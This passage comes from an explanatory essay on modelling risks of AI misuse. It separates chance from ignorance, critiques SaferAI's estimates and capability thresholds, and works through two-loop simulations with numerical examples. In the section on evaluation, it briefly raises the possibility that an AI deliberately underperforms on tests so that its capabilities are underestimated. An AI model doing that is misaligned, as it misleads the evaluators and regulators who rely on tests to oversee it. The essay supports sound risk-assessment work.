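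They therefore make a strong claim only about public access, where the added loss exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of estimates. For access limited to vetted users, the answer depends on the assumed values. This is a sensible way to use uncertain estimates, much like using bounds to decide whether a defence is worth its price.

Leaving out chance is a bigger problem. The $1 billion threshold comes from SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that defines a catastrophe partly by the property damage from a single incident. The estimate, however, is a sum of average losses over a year, and about 73% of it comes from attacks such as phishing, which individually cost far too little to meet the threshold. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a reference point. But the two types of attack in the earlier table have the same average annual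 loss, even though only the rare type could produce an incident that the law would count. Estimating how likely such an incident is would require the distribution of damage from single attacks, which none of these models provides.

The paper also proposes a test that doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. Developers would have an AI attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network several times, and would have to strengthen their safeguards if its success rate was distinguishable from zero. Chance affects the outcome of each run, which is aleatory uncertainty, but there is also epistemic uncertainty about the AI's underlying success rate. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, succeeded in two runs out of ten, so its true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 56%.

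To prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, it would apply only if the lower end of this interval was above zero. But with this type of interval, the lower end is above zero after even one success (about 0.25% for one success in ten runs), so one lucky run would still trigger the rule. An AI with a true success rate of 5% would trigger it in about 40% of ten-run tests.

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a threshold. Anthropic has published results from trials of how much its models help people with relevant tasks. Two successive models raised scores by factors of 1.82 and 1.97, just below the company's preset limit of 2. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the apparent rise may have been due to chance. A higher score on these tasks also does not necessarily mean a higher probability of a successful attack.

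Current models of AI misuse describe a preferred threshold, based on how much AI raises the probability of a successful attack. Experts would estimate the increase at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. An AI would fail the test if the overall increase was above some factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. Because this percentile would reflect epistemic uncertainty, the test would be stricter for AIs that nobody understands well. An AI that certainly raised the probability by a factor of 1.8 would pass, whereas one with an 85% chance of making no difference and a 15% chance of tripling the probability would fail, although its average factor is only 1.3. This may be a reasonable precaution, and it would give developers a reason to run better trials. But the test leaves out how many people might attempt an attack and how much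 harm would follow, so it could not show how likely a catastrophe is.

### What risk modellers say they need

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a workshop in which 22 experts considered where the field should go next. Four of the paper's eleven authors work at SaferAI, so it is partly the modellers' view of their own work.

They want models to give decision makers outputs such as the probability that harm will exceed a given level within a given period. They correctly describe SaferAI's output as uncertainty intervals on expected annual damage, but do not point out that one cannot calculate this probability from such intervals.

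Most current models of AI misuse assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling the links between parameters is laborious, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be related and ten have 45. Each link also needs an estimate, which may be so uncertain that including it makes the model worse.

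The report describes a model design that could represent different forms of uncertainty separately. The design is a network of linked causes that includes both the attackers' abilities and the defenders' measures. The report also recommends building several models of the same risk and comparing them. Disagreements between the models show which assumptions matter most, and readers lose that information if analysts report only the average.

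The report ends with a list of research priorities, including better tests of AI systems, checks on simulated experts and ways to combine models. The list does not include adding chance in outcomes to the models or separating it from ignorance. A model could give the probability that harm exceeds a given level without separating the two, but it would have to include both.

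## How could a model of AI misuse keep the two apart?

A two-loop simulation would handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately. In a footnote to their method paper, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI list it among the extensions they left out to keep the first version simple, and write that it would fit their model's structure. An analyst adding it would first have to decide which inputs belong in which loop.

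### Sorting the inputs

Models of misuse usually multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the amount of harm. Each factor contains more than one kind of uncertainty.

| Input | Kind | Place in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts a year | Ignorance | Outer loop |
| Number of attempts in a particular year, given that average | Chance | Inner loop |
| How much an AI system raises the probability of success | Ignorance | Outer loop |
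| Properties of the weapon, such as an infectious dose | Ignorance | Outer loop |
| Harm from one attack, given those properties | Chance | Inner loop |
| Differences in skill between attackers | Variability | Inner loop, one draw per attacker |
| Choice of target or route | Decision | Worked out from what the attackers know and want |

If groups make an average of 200 attempts a year, the yearly number will usually vary between about 170 and 230 by chance alone. But nobody has counted the attempts, and the true average might be 50 or 800.

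An unknown parameter has one fixed value, so one practical test is whether the next attacker would face the same value. Uncertainty about a particular agent's infectious dose is epistemic because the dose is the same for every group that uses the agent, whereas uncertainty about the weather is aleatory because the weather varies between attacks.

Skill can belong in both loops. Attackers differ, so the analyst should draw each one's skill separately in the inner loop. But the analyst may also not know what share of attackers are skilled, and that share belongs in the outer loop. The analyst can also draw the attackers' knowledge and aims in the outer loop and use them to calculate which target the attackers choose, as with the informed attackers described earlier.

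SaferAI's cyber report divides uplift into three kinds. AI can make an attack more likely to succeed, let attackers launch more attacks, or help them reach larger and better defended victims. All three depend partly on how capable the AI is, which is unknown.

### When one AI system helps every attacker

If a widely used AI system turns out to help attackers more than experts expected, it helps many of them at once. The same is true if someone publishes a way around its safeguards. Analysts who treat the success of each attempt as independent will miss this.

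Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year with the help of the same AI system. The analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that each attempt has a 0.0001 probability of success, and a 10% chance that the AI is much more useful and the probability is 0.01. The average probability is 0.00109, so the expected number of successes is 200 × 0.00109, or 0.218 a year.

A careless program might draw the probability afresh for every attempt. A correct one would draw it once and use it for all 200. Both give 0.218 expected successes, but they disagree about everything else:

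| | Drawn afresh for each attempt | Drawn once for all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Probability of at least one | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of three or more | 0.145% | 3.2% |
| Average number of successes in a year that has any | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The careless program overstates the chance of a year with at least one successful attack by a factor of two, and understates the chance of a cluster of three or more by a factor of about 22. When the analyst draws the probability once, nearly all of the risk of a cluster comes from the 10% chance that the AI is very useful. In that case the expected number of successes is 2, so three or more would be unsurprising.

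The first column would be correct if the two probabilities described people instead of the AI. Suppose 200 different attackers make one attempt each, and each has a 10% chance of being skilled enough to succeed 1% of the time. The analyst should draw a new success probability for every attempt. If ten groups make 20 attempts each and skill varies only between groups, the analyst should draw once per group. The probability of at least one success is then 18%, and the probability of three or more is 0.42%. So it matters a great deal how the analyst classifies the 10%, even though the expected number of successes is the same in each case.

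Real uplift is probably only partly shared, because attackers use different AI systems and some get more out of them than others. The 3.2% also assumes that nobody reacts between attacks. The developer might prevent a third success by withdrawing the AI after the first, but this would not help if the attacks came within a few days of one another or if attackers ran the AI on their own computers.

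Attacks can also cluster for reasons other than the analyst's ignorance. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* separates "objective" dependence between random events from "state-of-knowledge" dependence between uncertain estimates of their probabilities. If one group's success inspires others to try, the events themselves are linked, and the analyst should model that link in the inner loop. Shared uplift links the estimates, because any error the analyst makes about it affects the estimate for every attempt.

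Sharing can change the average too. If a very useful AI also attracted more attackers, raising the number of attempts from 200 to 400, the expected number of successes would be 0.9 × 200 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 400 × 0.01, or 0.418. An analyst who multiplied the average number of attempts (220) by the average probability (0.00109) would get only 0.24.

### Running the simulation

A model that kept chance and ignorance apart could work as follows:

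1. List every input, and record whether it represents chance, ignorance, variability or a decision. The US Environmental Protection Agency makes a similar request in EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), which covers polluted sites. It asks assessors to mark each distribution as variability or uncertainty.
2. Draw one value for each shared unknown, such as the AI's uplift and the average number of attempts. If an unknown affects several inputs, use the same draw in all of them.
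3. Work out which targets and routes the attackers would choose.
4. With those values fixed, simulate many separate years. For each year, draw the number of attempts, the skill of each attacker, whether each attempt succeeds and how much harm it does.
5. Store the harm in every simulated year, and also the average over those years, which is the conditional mean.
6. Return to step 2 and repeat a few hundred times or more.
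7. Pool all the simulated years to get the combined distribution, and report it beside the band of conditional means.

Existing software can do all of this. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) describes the same nesting in the Dakota toolkit, which can also combine the results into a probability box.

For the 200 attempts, the analyst might report this:

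| | If the AI helps little (90%) | If it helps a lot (10%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 0.02 | 2 | 0.218 |
| Probability of at least one | 2% | 87% | 10% |
| Probability of three or more | 0.0001% | 32% | 3.2% |

The band for the conditional mean runs from 0.02 to 2. SaferAI's charts show this kind of band, in dollars. The band alone does not show how likely a cluster is, and the last column gives the 10% without showing that it is an average of 2% and 87%.

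The band can be too wide if the inner loop simulates too few years for each draw. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) covers using nested simulation to put an interval around a mean, and notes that the statistics become more complicated when the analyst has to estimate each mean by simulation. In the example, if the AI helps little, 100 simulated years would contain only two successes on average, and about one set of 100 years in seven would contain none. The analyst would record an average of zero for those sets when the true figure is 0.02. The analyst can easily avoid this problem here by calculating the average directly, as 200 times the probability of success. A more complicated model may require a great many simulated years for every draw.

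### What tests of an AI system can narrow

Testing an AI can narrow the band by reducing ignorance about uplift, but it cannot make the outcome of an attack less variable. Suppose a test proved that the probability of success was 0.01. The expected number of successes would rise from 0.218 to 2, but there would still be a 13% chance of a year with none and a 5% chance of a year with five or more.

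Most tests are less conclusive. Suppose a trial with volunteers gives a worrying result 80% of the time if the AI helps a lot and 20% of the time if it helps little. A worrying result would raise the probability that the AI helps a lot from 10% to 31%, and the expected number of successes to 0.63. A reassuring result would lower them to 2.7% and 0.07. If the 10% instead described differences in skill between attackers, the same trial would not change the analyst's forecast for the coming year.

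Attacks also provide evidence about whether the AI helps a lot. A single success would raise the probability that it does from 10% to 92%, and a year in which all 200 attacks failed would lower it to 1.5%. Such a year would be stronger evidence than the reassuring trial, but if the AI does help a lot, waiting a year to find out would mean two successful attacks on average.

Intelligence agencies have to estimate how many groups want to attack, and laboratories have to measure how potent an agent is, because better tests of an AI would show neither. According to Murray and colleagues, the most comprehensive evidence about an AI comes from trials with people and from experts' attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. However, these are expensive, cover only the AI that was tested and soon go out of date, so SaferAI relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Jackson and colleagues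 think benchmarks are most useful for showing whether an AI has a capability, and less useful for showing how likely or harmful its use would be.

Testers can also underestimate the risk in every scenario at once, either because they fail to get the best performance out of an AI or because the AI deliberately performs badly. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter once modellers include it. Suppose an analyst has ten scenarios, each with an expected loss of $1 billion, and sees a 20% chance that the testers missed a capability that would triple every loss. The expected total is $14 billion. If the program draws the mistake separately for each scenario, the total will usually be within a few billion dollars of that. The program should instead draw the mistake once for all ten scenarios, which makes the total either $10 billion or $30 billion.

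Ignorance about uplift may even grow. To measure uplift, researchers need to know how often attackers would succeed without AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that this data will become harder to find as AI spreads into ordinary work, and that researchers may eventually have to recruit people for trials to get a baseline.

Test results are also less useful without a measure of uncertainty. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of bias in hiring tools and found that 75% of results came with no estimate of variability. Hiring differs greatly from terrorism, but an analyst who received misuse test results without such an estimate would have to guess how far to move the 10%.

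### Can experts tell chance from ignorance?

The outer loop requires an estimate of how unsure experts are about an average, which experts may confuse with how much attacks vary. SaferAI asks for the first and explicitly rules out the second, but it is hard to check that experts follow the instruction.

In one experiment, SaferAI's researchers replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario with false ones, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review the estimates, warning that some might be false. The expert objected to all three. For one step, the original estimate was 50% (range 20% to 90%) and the false one was 85% (range 60% to 95%). The expert suggested 60% (range 40% to 80%), which is fairly close to the original estimate, but the expert's range is 40 points wide and the original was 70. One answer from one expert proves little, but experts may well agree more about averages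 than about how unsure they should be.

Analysts can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by asking experts only about events, so the experts do not need to know the words "aleatory" and "epistemic". For the invented weapon from the first section, which works with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, an analyst can ask an expert how likely it is to work, and then how the answer would change if a different group had just succeeded with the same instructions. An expert who is unsure whether the instructions are any good should raise the estimate from 30% to about 43%. One who thinks the instructions are equally good for everyone, but that half of all groups are clumsy, should stay at 30%. This method works only if the expert can update sensibly, which many people find hard.

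There is some precedent for asking experts harder questions. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* discusses asking them how unsure they are of a variance. However, experts on medical trials have seen many patients, while nobody has seen many biological attacks.

If it is still unclear whether an input is aleatory or epistemic, the analyst can run the model with each label, as PNNL did for reactors. In the example, switching the label on the 10% changes the probability of a cluster by a factor of 22, so anyone planning for clusters has to decide which label is right or report both results. Switching it doesn't change the expected number of successes, so someone who needs only that number doesn't have to choose.

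### Does a second layer add false precision?

The 10% chance of a very useful AI is a guess, and the simulation makes it look more precise than it is. Some of the experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report were sceptical of detailed models for this reason. They worried that when the data are poor, detail gives a false sense of accuracy and the results depend heavily on weak assumptions.

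A model without the outer loop has the same problem, though. An analyst who draws every attempt separately is making a precise assumption, that the attempts share no unknowns, and for a widely used AI system it is almost certainly wrong. Giving equal weight to the two columns of the earlier table would put the probability of three or more successes at 1.7%, which is still more than 11 times the probability when attempts share no unknowns.

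A forecast of one year does not need a third loop for doubt about the 10%, or a fourth for doubt about that doubt. The probability of three or more successes rises in proportion to this number, so it depends only on the number's average. If the analyst thinks the 10% could equally well be 5% or 15%, the probability is still 3.2%. The 2008 committee made the same argument one level down, about branch probabilities.

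An analyst can avoid guessing how the attempts are linked by reporting bounds. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* uses Fréchet bounds, which hold for any dependence between events. If each of the 200 attempts has a 0.00109 probability of success, the probability of at least one success is between 0.109% and 21.8%, however the attempts are linked. By similar reasoning, the probability of three or more is between 0 and 7.3%. These ranges are wide because they assume nothing about the links, so they leave out what an analyst may already believe, such as that most attackers use the same few AI systems.

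The objection is strongest against models with many shared unknowns and a separate estimate for every link between them. It seems better to start with one shared unknown, how useful the AI is, and give it two or three possible values. Readers can then see where the result comes from and replace the 10% with their own estimate.

### The cost, and when a simpler model is better

Experts are scarce, and according to Murray and colleagues, a single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, SaferAI did not ask how AI would affect steps that already had a success probability above 85%, since there was little room for improvement.

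A modeler could do much of the separation without asking experts more questions. SaferAI's experts already give a range for each average, which is what the outer loop needs. Once the program has drawn an average number of attempts and a probability of success, it can simulate the number of successes with standard formulas, as in the example. The main missing input is how much the harm varies from one successful attack to the next. Experts would have to estimate that separately, and for rare disasters it may be the hardest estimate to make.

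EPA recommends adding complexity in stages. Assessors begin with single numbers, move to a one-loop simulation if that would help the decision, and use two loops only at the third stage. At each stage they weigh the time and effort against the value of the information. They can keep single numbers for inputs that hardly affect the result. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) likewise advises that assessors need not, and cannot, quantify every source of uncertainty separately, but should express the combined effect of as many as they can.

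The first stage is often enough. If an official needs only the expected harm and the inputs share no unknowns, a model that uses the average of each input gives about the same answer as a full simulation, as Deng (2018) notes for reactor safety. If attacks are small and very numerous, chance averages out over a year, so the analyst can leave out the inner loop. If officials only want to know which of several defences is best, simple models may give the same ranking even when their totals differ, which Jackson and colleagues consider a good sign in itself.

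A simple model can also show when a more complicated one would be worth building. Suppose a health service can cope with two successful attacks a year and wants to know whether to prepare for more. An analyst can work out both columns of the table for the 200 attempts in a few minutes, which gives risks of 0.145% and 3.2%. If the service would prepare at the lower risk, or would not prepare even at the higher one, it doesn't need to know how much of the uplift is shared. If it would prepare only at a risk of 1% or more, the decision depends on how much is shared, and it would be worth asking experts to estimate that.
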